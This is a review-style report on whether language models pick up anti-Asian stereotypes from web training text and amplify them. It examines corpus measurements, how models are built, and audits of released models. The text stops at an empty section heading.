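# Whether language models entrench and amplify anti-Asian bias from web training text

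## The argument and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train them mostly on text from the web, and some of that text stereotypes Asian people, meaning that it assumes a person has certain traits because they are Asian. A common worry is that models learn these stereotypes, strengthen them, and pass them on to users.

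In *Understanding Asian Stereotyping and Bias in LLMs*, a Stanford student paper from about 2024, Flora Huang argues that stereotyping of Asian people has grown in recent years, partly through racism around COVID-19, and has spread most in digital spaces. Because English is the common language of the international web, the prejudices of English-speaking countries spread with it. Developers build their training text from whatever is readily available online, which has contributed to what Huang calls "the entrenchment of bias" in language models. Companies then release the models to the public, "potentially proliferating anti-Asian sentiments". Huang concludes that since models may "perpetuate and amplify existing biases", the bias could keep growing and worsen public opinion of Asian people. Huang hedges most of these steps with "may" or "potentially", so the argument is a warning about a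 risk. Huang tests part of it by prompting four released models and surveying students, and leaves the models' training text to future work.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave an earlier, more general version of this warning in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that a large amount of web text is not necessarily diverse. Younger people and people in rich countries write a disproportionate share of it, harassment makes the big sites less welcoming to others, crawlers tend to find the pages with the most links, and filters then remove more text. Each step gives the dominant view an advantage. Models trained on the result will "reproduce and even amplify" its biases, and as people share the models' text, it will reinforce readers' stereotypes and enter the training text of later models. This loop is one way the bias could keep growing, as Huang suggests. They also warned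 of "value-lock", in which a model keeps the attitudes of the years its text came from even as social movements change how people talk about a group.

### The main stereotypes

Most of the research on stereotypes of Asian people concerns the United States, and three of them come up constantly.

The model minority stereotype is the belief that Asian people are studious, successful and compliant. *Internalization of the model minority myth* (Yi, La and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the picture of a minority that rose in society through education and hard work. The perpetual foreigner stereotype is the belief that people of Asian descent never fully belong to the country they live in, however many generations their families have been there. *FOBism Unveiled* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a study of prejudice among Asian Americans against recent immigrants, gives the everyday example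 of someone who asks an Asian American "Where are you from?" and, after hearing the answer, asks where they are *really* from. The study traces the US government's incarceration of Japanese Americans during the Second World War to the same belief.

"Yellow peril" is the oldest of the three labels and the most openly hostile. According to Wang and colleagues, it arose in the late nineteenth century, when employers hired Chinese immigrants at low wages and white workers lost their jobs. It portrays the East as a threat to the West's existence, and Western powers soon used it to justify colonialism in China. It also portrays Asian people as unclean, so Americans have used it to blame them for outbreaks of disease, including bubonic plague, as Yi and colleagues note, and this blame returned with COVID-19.

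The flattering picture of Asian Americans and the hostile ones are more compatible than they seem. Yi and colleagues explain this with the theory of racial triangulation, which holds that American society ranks Asian Americans above Black Americans as a success story while shutting them out as not really American. The success story is also harmful, because it hides the health problems and discrimination that Asian Americans face and gives people a way to disparage other minorities. Since praise can carry a stereotype too, a test that counts only hostile words will miss a language model that describes every Asian person as disciplined and good at mathematics.

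"Asian" is also a broad label. Huang cautions that stereotypes affect Asian groups unequally. Wang and colleagues point out that Central, South and Western Asians were stereotyped as terrorists after the September 2001 attacks, an image that has little to do with the model minority stereotype.

### How developers build a model

Most developers don't disclose how they build their language models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has published nearly all the details for one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started with 252.6 billion documents in 104 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk. Filters removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and everything that was not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates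 reduced that to 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the pages by topic and quality score, gave science and software a larger share than they have on the web, dropped poor pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The final mix, called the pretraining corpus, contained about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Web pages made up 76.1% of it, and academic papers and computer code made up most of the rest.

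All this sorting matters for stereotypes because it leaves a corpus quite different from the web. Deduplication reduces a racist rant copied word for word on a thousand sites to a single copy. But a fluent, well-edited article with a stereotype in its third paragraph passes all these filters and may be included several times. Stereotyped text could therefore make up a larger or smaller share of the corpus than of the web, and we can't tell which without examining the corpus.

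Then training begins. A model is in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program checks which token did come next, calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. It repeats this across the whole corpus.

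Suppose a corpus contains many similar sentences about a Chinese neighbour's job, and the next word is "engineer" in 30 out of 100 of them. The model's average penalty is lowest when it gives "engineer" a probability of exactly 0.3, and higher at 0.1 or 0.5. Next-word prediction by itself therefore rewards a model for reproducing the corpus's patterns, including its stereotypes, without exaggerating them or toning them down. Measurements are needed to show how closely real models do this.

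Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, since it may well answer a question with more questions. The Olmo team also gave its base model a shorter late round of training on 100 billion tokens, more than half of them from sources that it labels synthetic, meaning largely text that other models wrote or rewrote. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In preference training, they use pairs of answers to shift the model towards the better answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. Ettinger and colleagues made several quite different models from the same base in this way.

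Building the base model took over 90% of the computing power, yet post-training shapes much of what a user sees. It can teach a model to decline to answer when someone asks what Asian people are like. It can also add stereotypes from the people or models that wrote the training examples.

The last step is releasing the model. Some developers offer it only as a service, through a website or a paid connection for other companies' software, and can change it whenever they like. Others publish the weights, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can download the model, run it and train it further. This report counts both kinds as released models because the public can use them.

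### Five premises

To get from web text to anti-Asian sentiment, the argument needs five claims:

1. Web text carries anti-Asian stereotypes.
2. Released models show these stereotypes, and show them because they learned them from that text.
3. Models make the stereotypes stronger.
4. The bias is hard to remove.
5. Released models worsen people's attitudes to Asian people, or the treatment Asian people get.

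Each of these premises can be true while the next is false. The web can be full of stereotypes and a released model nearly free of them, if the developer filtered out the worst pages or if post-training taught the model not to generalise about ethnic groups. The premise about released models also combines two claims, that they stereotype Asian people and that the stereotypes come from web text, and the first can be true without the second. A model might have learned the stereotypes from its post-training examples, in which case cleaning up the web text would not help much.

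A model can learn a stereotype without strengthening it. Amplification, in the strict sense, means showing an association more strongly than comparable passages of the training text do. If the model makes the Chinese neighbour an engineer 30 times out of 100, as its corpus does, it has reproduced the association but not amplified it. A model could also exaggerate a stereotype badly and still lose it after modest further training. And a bias could persist through every attempt to remove it without changing anyone's mind, if users mostly ask about code, recipes and homework and seldom see a sentence about Asian people.

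The last premise does not depend on all of the earlier ones. A model that only repeats what is already on the web could still do harm if enough people read its output. Rejecting the claim that models strengthen stereotypes therefore does not answer the worry about sentiment.

Huang uses the same words for several of these claims, as the wider debate tends to. In one passage, "amplify" refers to models acting on a bias when someone uses them for hiring or medical decisions, which is a claim about how people are treated. In another, it refers to bias reaching further as AI tools become more widespread, and in the conclusion, to bias growing over time. None of these uses compares a model with its training text. Huang mostly uses "entrenchment" to mean that the bias has got into the models. Whether it would stay there if developers tried to remove it is a separate question, which the fourth premise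 addresses.

### Who can read the training text

A researcher needs both a model and its training corpus to check whether the model learned a stereotype from the corpus or made it stronger. Hardly any large company provides the corpus. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items and found that training data was among the topics they disclosed least. Thirty-four of the items concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. On those items, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three points, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the team had replaced more than half of the items and made several others stricter.

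Commercial secrecy and legal risk probably both contribute to developers' silence about their training text. Copyright holders have sued developers over training text, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Some developers also license text from publishers or train on their own users' data, and could hardly post either online.

Publishing a model's weights does not reveal what text it was trained on. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let people download their flagship models, yet Wan and colleagues gave the three an average of only 30 points out of 100. A researcher can ask such a model a million questions and still not know how often "Asian" appeared next to "good at math" in its training text.

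This is why a few less famous models that come with their training data matter so much for the argument. These fully open models include the Olmo family and Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. A researcher can count how often a group and a trait occur together in the corpus, prompt the model on the same subject and compare the two. Olmo 3 also comes with its post-training data and copies of the model from intermediate stages, so researchers can look for the point at which an association appears or fades.

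Most people don't use these models, however. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, probably far fewer than the biggest commercial systems. Applying a finding about Olmo to ChatGPT also means assuming that both were trained on similar text and in similar ways. That assumption is reasonable for pretraining, since developers crawl much the same web, but less safe for post-training, where companies differ more and disclose little.

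### Portrayal and unequal treatment

The fifth premise covers attitudes *or* treatment because researchers distinguish two kinds of harm that a biased system can do. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard terms. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group unfavourably, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. A chatbot that writes every Asian character in a story as a shy programmer does representational harm. If a company uses a model to rank job applicants, and the model ranks Asian applicants lower for management posts because it rates them as less assertive, it treats them unequally, which is an allocational harm. The same stereotype might move them up the list for engineering posts,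 which would be unfair to other applicants.

The way a group is portrayed can lead to unequal treatment. Huang cites a survey by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), for the claim that models learn bias from their training data. The same survey states that representational harms can perpetuate allocational ones. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on how to build tests for language models, likewise describes portrayal as "often upstream" of unequal treatment, and adds that it can be damaging in its own right. For example, reading a demeaning description of their own group can harm a person even if they don't lose a job because of it.

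But "can lead to" is a causal claim, and researchers have often assumed it without checking. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave unfair allocation as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many of the others pointed to stereotypes in a system and imagined their effect on, say, résumé screening without measuring it. Huang does the same in the conclusion, moving from the tone of a model's answers about Asian people to the danger of letting models evaluate résumés and write letters of recommendation.

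## Anti-Asian stereotypes in web text

Racist text about Asian people is easy to find on the web, but a language model will learn stereotypes from it only if they are fairly common and remain in the text that developers train on. Researchers have partly measured this in news articles, tweets and a few pretraining corpora. Most measured how negative the text was because that is easier than identifying stereotypes, but negative text and stereotypes overlap only partly.

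### News and tweets around the pandemic

The broadest measurement comes from the news. In *Anti-Asian Sentiments During the COVID-19 Pandemic Across 20 Countries*, Ng (2021) analyzed about 1.5 billion words of online newspaper and magazine articles from October 2019 to May 2020. Ng tested for co-occurrence by looking for words that appeared within six words of "Asian", "Asians", "Asia", "Chinese", "China", "Wuhan" or "Hubei" more often than chance would predict.

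Ng measured sentiment using the words that appeared unusually often near a target word. If the target appears *A* times and another word *B* times in a corpus of *N* words, chance alone would put them together in a 12-word window about 12 × *A* × *B* / *N* times. Ng kept only words that appeared near the target at least eight times as often as chance predicts (a base-2 logarithm of 3 or more). Two people rated the resulting 85,827 words from 1 ("dirty", "dangerous") to 5 ("hero", "venerable"). Each month's sentiment score was the average rating, weighted by how often each word appeared.

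The score was close to neutral in late 2019, fell to its lowest point in February 2020 and had partly recovered by May. The overall decline was statistically significant but shallow, with a fitted slope of −0.03. That fits Huang's claim that the pandemic made things worse, but eight months of data can't show that they have kept getting worse since.

The choice of target words is a bigger problem. Four of the seven are places, and in February 2020 newspapers were reporting heavily on the lockdown and deaths in Wuhan. Ng's examples of negative words include "crisis" and "chaos", so even a sympathetic article about people in Wuhan could have lowered the score. They also include "anti-china", which journalists may use to report prejudice rather than express it.

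For *Not All Asians are the Same*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 2,633,687 tweets from August 2019 to July 2020 that mentioned Asia, an Asian country or an Asian group. They labelled about 10,300 of them by hand and trained a classifier on those labels to sort the rest. It flagged 383,546 tweets, or 14.6%, as anti-Asian. The label covers negative sentiment about Asia, Asian people or any "Asian-signaling object", so it includes attacks on the Chinese government. The leading topic in the most toxic tweets about China was communism and the government, and in those about India it was the conflict with Pakistan.

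The 14.6% figure is also uncertain. When the team tested the classifier on hand-labelled tweets, about 73% of those it flagged were anti-Asian. But the team had drawn these tweets in equal numbers from every tenth of a toxicity scale, so the sample was much more toxic than Twitter as a whole, and 34% of it was anti-Asian. Where anti-Asian tweets are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged tweets. The classifier wrongly flagged about 14% of the test tweets that were not anti-Asian, and at that rate false alarms alone could account for nearly all of the 383,546 flagged tweets. The false-alarm rate must be lower for at least some groups, because the classifier flagged only 2.4% of tweets about Japan. Still, the number of anti-Asian tweets could be well below the headline figure.

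The classifier flagged 23% of tweets about China and 21% of those about India, but only 9% of those that referred to Asia or Asians in general. These differences are probably more informative than a single figure for "anti-Asian" sentiment, which mostly reflects feelings about two large countries in the middle of political conflicts.

The tweets are mixed evidence that hostility grew. Their number jumped in the week of March 2020 when the US government declared a national emergency, but their average toxicity was highest in August 2019, before the pandemic, during the protests in Hong Kong and the dispute over Kashmir. Wu and colleagues also searched for a long list of anti-Asian slurs and found almost none, apparently because Twitter had deleted those tweets before researchers or web crawlers could copy them.

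Sentiment scores give little information about what the hostile text claims. *Anti-Asian sentiment on social media and mental health*, a systematic review of research on the pandemic, reports that online hate portrayed Asian Americans as "foreign" or a "threat". These portrayals are the perpetual foreigner and yellow peril stereotypes.

### Inside the training corpora

A developer's training corpus can be quite different from Twitter or the news. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the corpus that EleutherAI later used to train its Pythia models. Its 22 sources include filtered web pages, books, medical papers, court opinions and computer code, but no collection of tweets.

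Gao and colleagues checked which words in The Pile appeared in the same sentence as phrases like "asian man" or "white woman". They used phrases because "black" and "white" on their own often just mean colours. They then averaged the sentiment of the nearby words, using a dictionary that gives each word a score. The average was −0.028 for "Asian", −0.024 for "Hispanic", −0.114 for "White" and −0.148 for "Black", so on this measure The Pile is less negative around mentions of Asian people than around mentions of white people. Gao and colleagues suggest that all four scores are negative because such phrases often come from news reports describing suspects.

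The team also listed the adjectives and adverbs most strongly tied to each group. About half of the words for "Asian" refer to nationalities or regions, such as "chinese", "vietnamese" and "western". Others include "best", "international", "foreign" and "dietary", the last of which probably comes from medical papers. "Foreign" would fit the perpetual foreigner stereotype, but the word alone can't show whether the sentences treated Asian Americans as outsiders or were about visitors from abroad. The list does not include words typical of the model minority stereotype, such as "studious" or "hardworking".

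How much text mentions Asian people at all? A team at Meta counted the documents that contain various identity words in four common sources of training text. Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *ROBBIE*, report these shares:

| Word | Common Crawl | OpenWebText2 (pages popular on Reddit) | Wikipedia | Hacker News (a technology forum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "european" | 4.73% | 4.14% | 4.95% | 2.02% |
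| "african" | 2.36% | 1.49% | 2.82% | 0.45% |
| "asian" | 1.59% | 1.20% | 2.02% | 0.65% |
| "hispanic" | 0.38% | 0.35% | 0.79% | 0.09% |

Roughly ten million of the about 642 million documents in the Common Crawl collection used for this count contained the word "asian". That figure doesn't include pages that use only "Chinese", "Indian" or "Korean". The text therefore gives a model trained on it many examples of how people write about Asians.

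These counts measure how often the text mentions a group, not how it portrays that group. Across gender, race, religion and age, Esiobu and colleagues found no strong relationship between how unevenly corpora mention groups and how biased two chatbots were. The test was weak, as they point out, because the chatbots had learned from different corpora.

### What word counts miss

A sentiment count, which tallies the positive and negative words near "Asian", can misread a sentence's attitude toward Asian people. The invented sentence "The mayor condemned a vicious attack on an Asian woman" would score as negative, though its writer sympathizes with the woman. "Asian pupils are naturally brilliant and disciplined", also invented, would score as positive despite being a textbook case of the model minority stereotype. The near-neutral score for "Asian" in The Pile could therefore mean that the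 text is mostly neutral, or that flattering and hostile stereotypes cancel out.

Quotation causes a similar problem. An article about harassment may repeat the insult, and campaigns against racism put "hate" and "Asian" side by side in their slogans. Text about the Chinese state is another problem. Ng's examples of common neutral words include "navy" and "military", which suggests that much of the text was about governments rather than people. An editorial against censorship in Beijing does not stereotype anyone, although a reader who dislikes the Chinese government may start to distrust Chinese neighbours.

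The results also depend on which list of positive and negative words researchers use. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens that Google researchers built from web pages. They compared paragraphs containing "Jewish" with paragraphs containing "Arab", and did not measure "Asian". With the word list they trusted most, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The 7.5-point gap shrank to 2.0 points with a second list and 1.4 with a third. The Pile's scores come from one list, so small differences between groups, like the one between "Asian" and "Hispanic", mean little.

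Averages also mix text from very different periods. C4 comes from a single snapshot of the web in April 2019, so it contains nothing about COVID-19, and the fall in sentiment that Ng measured came too late to affect it. Dodge and colleagues estimate that 92% of its pages date from 2011 to 2019, with some up to ten years older. About 2% of The Pile consists of Project Gutenberg books from before 1919, a period that overlaps with the decades when "yellow peril" writing spread. Training on The Pile uses those books two and a half times, on average, for every pass over the corpus.

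Co-occurrence is still of some use, because a base model learns which words tend to appear together whether or not the writer approved of the pairing. If "Asian" often appears near "foreign", the model may become more likely to predict "foreign" when "Asian" appears. But modern models also take the whole passage into account, and can learn that an article criticising insults usually puts them inside quotation marks. A count of nearby words can't show how strongly a model will learn the word association or the context in which it appears.

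Researchers can look beyond single words by using a language model to measure stereotypes in its training text. BERT models, an older and smaller kind of language model, predict a missing word in a sentence. Researchers can give them sentences about a trait, such as being trustworthy, and compare how likely the models rate "Chinese" and a nationality like "British" to fill the gap. BERT models trained on English books, news, Wikipedia and social media from before the pandemic associate Chinese people with being less friendly, less trustworthy and less assertive than people from English-speaking countries, but equally capable. Their associations with Japanese people are similar, while those with Korean people are weaker and more positive.

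This approach captures both the praise and the coldness, which a sentiment average combines into one score. But it measures web text only if the models reproduce that text faithfully, which is itself one of the claims to be established. It would be circular to use the same results as evidence about web text and as evidence that models learn from it.

### What filtering leaves behind

The choice of sources can matter as much as any filter. Dodge and colleagues repeated their comparison on two news sites within C4. In the *New York Times*, the gap between "Jewish" and "Arab" was 4.5 points. In *Al Jazeera*, it disappeared, with both groups at around 43% positive. That figure is not evidence of hostility toward either group, since war reporting puts grim words near everyone. But the comparison shows that developers change which words appear near a group's name when they include more of one site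 and less of another.

The hosting locations of C4's pages also suggest that outsiders wrote a large part of its text about Asian people, and outsiders are more likely to rely on stereotypes. The United States hosts 51.3% of the pages, and India hosts only 3.4% as many as the United States, although tens of millions of people in India speak English. However, where a page is hosted is a poor guide to who wrote it, because many sites rent servers abroad.

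Filters then remove much of the text. C4's builders deleted every page that contained any word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. This surely removed some open racism, along with pornography that sexualises Asian women, but it also removed a lot of harmless text. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, and others were about medicine, law or politics. Researchers also read a small sample of deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. They didn't do the same check for "Asian". The filter would also delete an essay that quoted an anti-Asian slur to condemn it, if the slur were on the list.

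Word lists, like Olmo 3's filters, easily miss polite stereotypes. Such filtering probably makes a corpus less hateful towards Asian people than the web is, while leaving milder stereotypes mostly intact. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have measured anti-Asian text before and after filtering.

Filters can also remove what members of a group write themselves. Dodge and colleagues estimated with a dialect classifier that C4's word list deleted 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. The list also deleted 7.2% of pages in a leftover category that the classifier's designers had originally meant to capture Asian-aligned English. This might suggest that Asian Americans' own writing survives about as well as white Americans'.

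That reading relies too heavily on the classifier. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers of African American Language to check texts from C4 that the same classifier had picked out. Even among texts the classifier labeled with at least 90% confidence, the speakers found features of the language in only 23%. The classifier's leftover category is unlikely to be a better guide to Asian American writing.

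Deas and colleagues provide the best recent figures on filtering, though for African American Language, not for Asian people. They searched 12 public corpora for African American Language and found it in about 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, but in only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. They also tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Language. If strict filters treat Asian writers' informal English the same way, Asian people will appear in these corpora mainly as others describe them in polished prose. Whether a different mix of text produces a less biased model is a separate question.

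### How far the premise holds

There appears to be no audit of Asian stereotypes in any recent large corpus. The Pile's table is from 2021 and gives "Asian" one sentiment score and a short list of words. Dolma, FineWeb and the Olmo 3 corpus are much larger and are public, so researchers could examine them the same way or, better, read a sample of passages. For each passage, they would need to record whether it is about people or a government, which Asian group it describes, and whether the writer endorses or criticises the stereotype.

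Stereotypes in text are hard to label reliably. When Deas and colleagues asked three annotators whether texts portrayed African American Language or its speakers in a stereotypical or harmful way, the annotators agreed no more often than chance would predict. Asian stereotypes might be even harder to label because many of them sound like compliments.

Web text contains anti-Asian stereotypes, and hostility toward Asian people on social media and in the news rose at least briefly in early 2020. Some of this text must end up in training corpora. There is much less evidence that training text is hostile to Asian people in general. In the one direct measurement, from The Pile, the words around "Asian" were close to neutral, and hostility on Twitter varied enormously between Asian groups. The little evidence on their content suggests that the stereotypes are mixed, presenting Asian people as competent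 but also cold and foreign. A model that copied such text faithfully would probably describe Asian people as capable, reserved and foreign more often than it insulted them.

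## Anti-Asian bias measured in released models

Researchers have prompted released models from most of the large developers to check whether stereotypes in web text show up in them. The models do stereotype Asian people, usually as clever but unassertive and sometimes as foreign. There is much less evidence that models are more negative about Asian people than about other groups, which Huang also concluded.

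### Huang's experiments

Huang tested four models: Google's Gemini 1.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and two much smaller models with published weights, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. The versions of each prompt differed only in the group they named (Asian, African, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, Pacific Islander or European), so any consistent difference between the answers must come from the name of the group.

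Huang wrote three sets of 10 to 15 prompt templates. In one set, a user asked for advice, for example on how to make friends as an Asian person. In another, the model had to finish a sentence such as "I hired a highly recommended Asian person because". In the last, the model had to write longer texts, including dating profiles and biographies for a company website. Huang scored the answers with a commercial Google tool that rates sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and compared each group's average with the overall average.

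| Prompts | How far group averages were from the overall average |
|---|---|
| Advice questions | −0.02 to 0.025 |
| Sentence completions | −0.07 to 0.05 |
| Profiles and biographies | −0.03 to 0.025 |

Asian people were the only group to come out below average in all three experiments, and they had the lowest average of any group on the advice questions. Huang calls this a "significant, if small" bias.

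These differences are tiny on a scale two points wide, and Huang gives no error bars or significance tests for them. Even if sentiment were unrelated to ethnicity, a group chosen in advance would fall below average in three separate experiments about one time in eight.

Such scores can be noisy. *From Minds to Models* (2026) scored 378 answers from three GPT models, also from −1 to 1, and the scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.5. If Huang's answers varied that much, an average over 60 of them (15 templates and four models) would typically be off by about 0.06 by chance, which is three times the largest shortfall on the advice questions. Using the same templates for every group cancels some of this noise, but Huang's averages don't show how much.

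The scoring tool is another weak point. Huang chose it partly because its scores varied little when different groups' names went into the same simple sentences. But even that variation may be too much, since a shift of 0.02 from the tool itself would be as large as some of the differences it was supposed to detect. The tool could also score cautious answers as hostile. Many of the models' answers included requests for more context or statements that judging someone by ethnicity would be racist. Answers full of words like "racist" and "harmful" may well get low scores. If the models gave more such answers about Asian people, the average score for Asian people would fall even though the answers were careful.

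The models' answers are better evidence of stereotyping than the scores. Llama listed "hard work, discipline, and attention to detail" as common traits of many Asian people. When Huang asked for a business leader's profile, several models included a line for a university degree more consistently for Asian leaders than for those of other groups. They also called Asian people "humble" and "respectful" more often. Huang found nothing about eating dogs or poor eyesight, two older and cruder stereotypes. Many answers barely differed between groups, and Llama gave nearly everyone the same hobbies in their dating profiles. Huang picked out these examples by reading and did not count them, so they show that the stereotypes occur but not how often.

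Huang then gave the models about 600 job titles from a US government database and asked, for each one, "what ethnicity would an average person predict this hypothetical person to be?" Of the jobs for which they gave an answer, the models labelled 25–40% Asian, with GPT-4o near the top at about 39%. Huang puts the Asian share of the population at only 5–10% in most English-speaking countries. For every model except Llama, the jobs labelled Asian also had a higher median income than the labelled jobs overall, which fits the model minority stereotype.

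This experiment can't show that the models hold the stereotype. They were asked what an average person would guess, so a model that accurately reports a common prejudice gives the same answer as a model that shares it. The baseline is also doubtful because the question doesn't mention a country. More than half of the world's people live in Asia, and compared with that share, 25–40% is too low. Mistral mostly declined to name an ethnicity, so its percentage comes from far fewer jobs than the other models' percentages.

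Huang surveyed 33 Stanford students, 25 of them of Asian descent. All 25 had seen or experienced Asian stereotyping online, but only two had come across it in a language model. On a seven-point scale comparing each setting with real life, the students gave stereotyping an average of 4.87 for digital spaces and 3 for language models. Huang tested both averages against a neutral value of 3.5, although the midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale is 4. More importantly, the students were a convenience sample, and Huang warns against treating the results as official. The survey also measures only what students had noticed. As Huang points out, most people's prompts never mention ethnicity, and a user who sees only one answer can't compare it with what someone else would have got.

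### Why sentiment scores disagree

Earlier studies of sentiment found no general negativity towards Asian people. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers had seven models write 800 continuations of each prompt, such as "The Asian man was very". They scored the words that appeared unusually often with each race using SentiWordNet, a dictionary that gives words positive and negative scores. "Asian" had the highest sentiment in three models and a consistently high score in the rest, while "Black" had the lowest in five. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) applied the same dictionary to another very large model and found similar sentiment for Asian and White people, and considerably more negative sentiment for Black people.

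The 2026 figures are closer to these results than to Huang's. In *From Minds to Models*, answers about Asian people averaged 0.54, second to answers about Europeans at 0.60. The control answers averaged 0.35, and answers about Middle Eastern people averaged 0.27. With 42 answers per group, each average has a standard error of about 0.08, so the order of the top few groups could easily be due to chance. But these figures don't suggest that GPT models are especially negative about Asian people.

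Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study scored. OpenAI's prompts produced adjectives describing a person, while Huang's advice questions produced whole paragraphs, often about a person's problems. Advice to an Asian user about speaking up in meetings or dealing with prejudice at work will contain more negative words than a description of an Asian man as "very intelligent". The type of model also matters, because GPT-3 was a base model that continued the text, while Huang's four had all been post-trained and were more likely to object to a question. OpenAI's team also reported rankings, which can make groups look far apart even when they are nearly level.

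As with web text, a sentiment score also combines praise and coldness in one number, so it may depend on which half of the stereotype the prompts bring out. This doesn't fully explain Huang's results, because the sentence-completion prompts produced the lowest scores, and at least one of them invited praise for a highly recommended employee.

### Competence, warmth and belonging

Measuring the parts of a stereotype separately is more informative. Psychologists often distinguish beliefs about a group's competence, such as how intelligent its members are, from beliefs about its warmth, such as how friendly they are. For Asian people, beliefs about whether they belong are just as important, because people can consider someone clever and kind and still stereotype them as a perpetual foreigner.

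The largest recent test covers the first two. Researchers and companies increasingly use language models to label texts, for example by tone or personality. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested whether a person's name changes the labels in 19 models from nine developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models read each of 211 short biographical texts with a first name typical of one ethnic group and again with a typically White name. They answered 39 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is intelligent, which produced just over four million answers.

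The table shows the main results for Asian names. The gap is the difference in "yes" answers per 100 compared with White names.

| Trait | Models that agreed on the direction | Average gap | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 17 of 19, higher | +4.3 | 4 |
| Creative | 15 of 19, higher | +2.6 | 2 |
| Confident | 18 of 19, lower | −3.6 | 3 |
| Sociable | 18 of 19, lower | −4.0 | 1 |
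| Leadership | 17 of 19, lower | −3.2 | 2 |
| Self-disciplined | 19 of 19, lower | −3.1 | 1 |

Asian names also scored 2.5 points lower on warmth. Törnberg calls this a "bamboo-ceiling" profile, after the barrier that keeps many Asian Americans out of senior posts even though employers respect their technical ability.

For Asian names, only 31 of the 741 gaps, one for each combination of model and question, were significant in Törnberg's test, which adjusts for the large number of comparisons. The agreement between models is more convincing. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, 18 or more out of 19 would lean the same way only about once in 13,000 tries. The true odds are less extreme, because all the models were given the same texts and names and were probably trained on similar web pages. A quirk in the choice of names could shift all their results in the same direction.

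Other minority groups share some of this profile. Seventeen models also rated people with Hispanic names as more intelligent, by 3.6 points, and the warmth gap was almost the same for Black names (−2.3) and Arab names (−2.4). All 19 models rated Asian names lower than White names on self-discipline, even though the model minority stereotype presents Asian people as highly disciplined and Huang's Llama described them that way. Since all four minority groups lost points on self-discipline, this looks more like a general preference for White names than a stereotype of Asian people. The best evidence for a distinctly Asian profile is the combination of the largest reported gain in intelligence with losses in confidence and sociability.

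The names may also signal more than ethnicity. Törnberg took first names from voter records in six Southern US states and kept those that a language model identified as most distinctive of each group. This makes the test clear but leaves out the many Asian Americans with names like Kevin or Grace. A very distinctive name may suggest a recent immigrant, so a model that rates that person as less confident could be reacting to assumed foreignness. For most Asian Americans, the effect of a name is probably smaller than these averages.

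The hiring question had the opposite result, with models tending to rate people with minority names as more hireable than people with White names. Törnberg suspects that developers trained the models to avoid this well-known form of discrimination and overcorrected, while doing little to change the stereotypes about character. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't test the same models before post-training. Still, an audit of hiring questions alone would miss the stereotypes.

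The earlier study *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) found similar traits with a different method. It combined 400 first names with 730 descriptions and measured the probability a model assigned to each sentence. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, Chinese women's names were associated with "good at math", "very smart" and "quiet", and Japanese women's with "shy", "cute" and "always cleaning". Any single description in these lists could be a chance result, because the study compared 40 groups for every description and flagged any group beyond a 1% threshold. Pure noise would have produced at least one flag for about a third of the descriptions, but only a fifth actually had one. Still, the descriptions for Asian women fit together and match familiar stereotypes, which random errors would rarely do.

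Siddique and colleagues also asked four models to invent characters for the names and told them to avoid stereotypes and clichés. For the Japanese name Kazuyo, Claude 3 Opus described a petite, shy librarian who enjoys bonsai gardening, origami and tea ceremonies. A simple classifier correctly guessed a character's ethnicity and gender from GPT-4o's profiles 33% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. Much of that accuracy came from religion, though, and making a Thai character Buddhist is often realistic. The classifier's success shows that the profiles differ between groups, but only some of those differences are harmful.

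### Asian characters in stories

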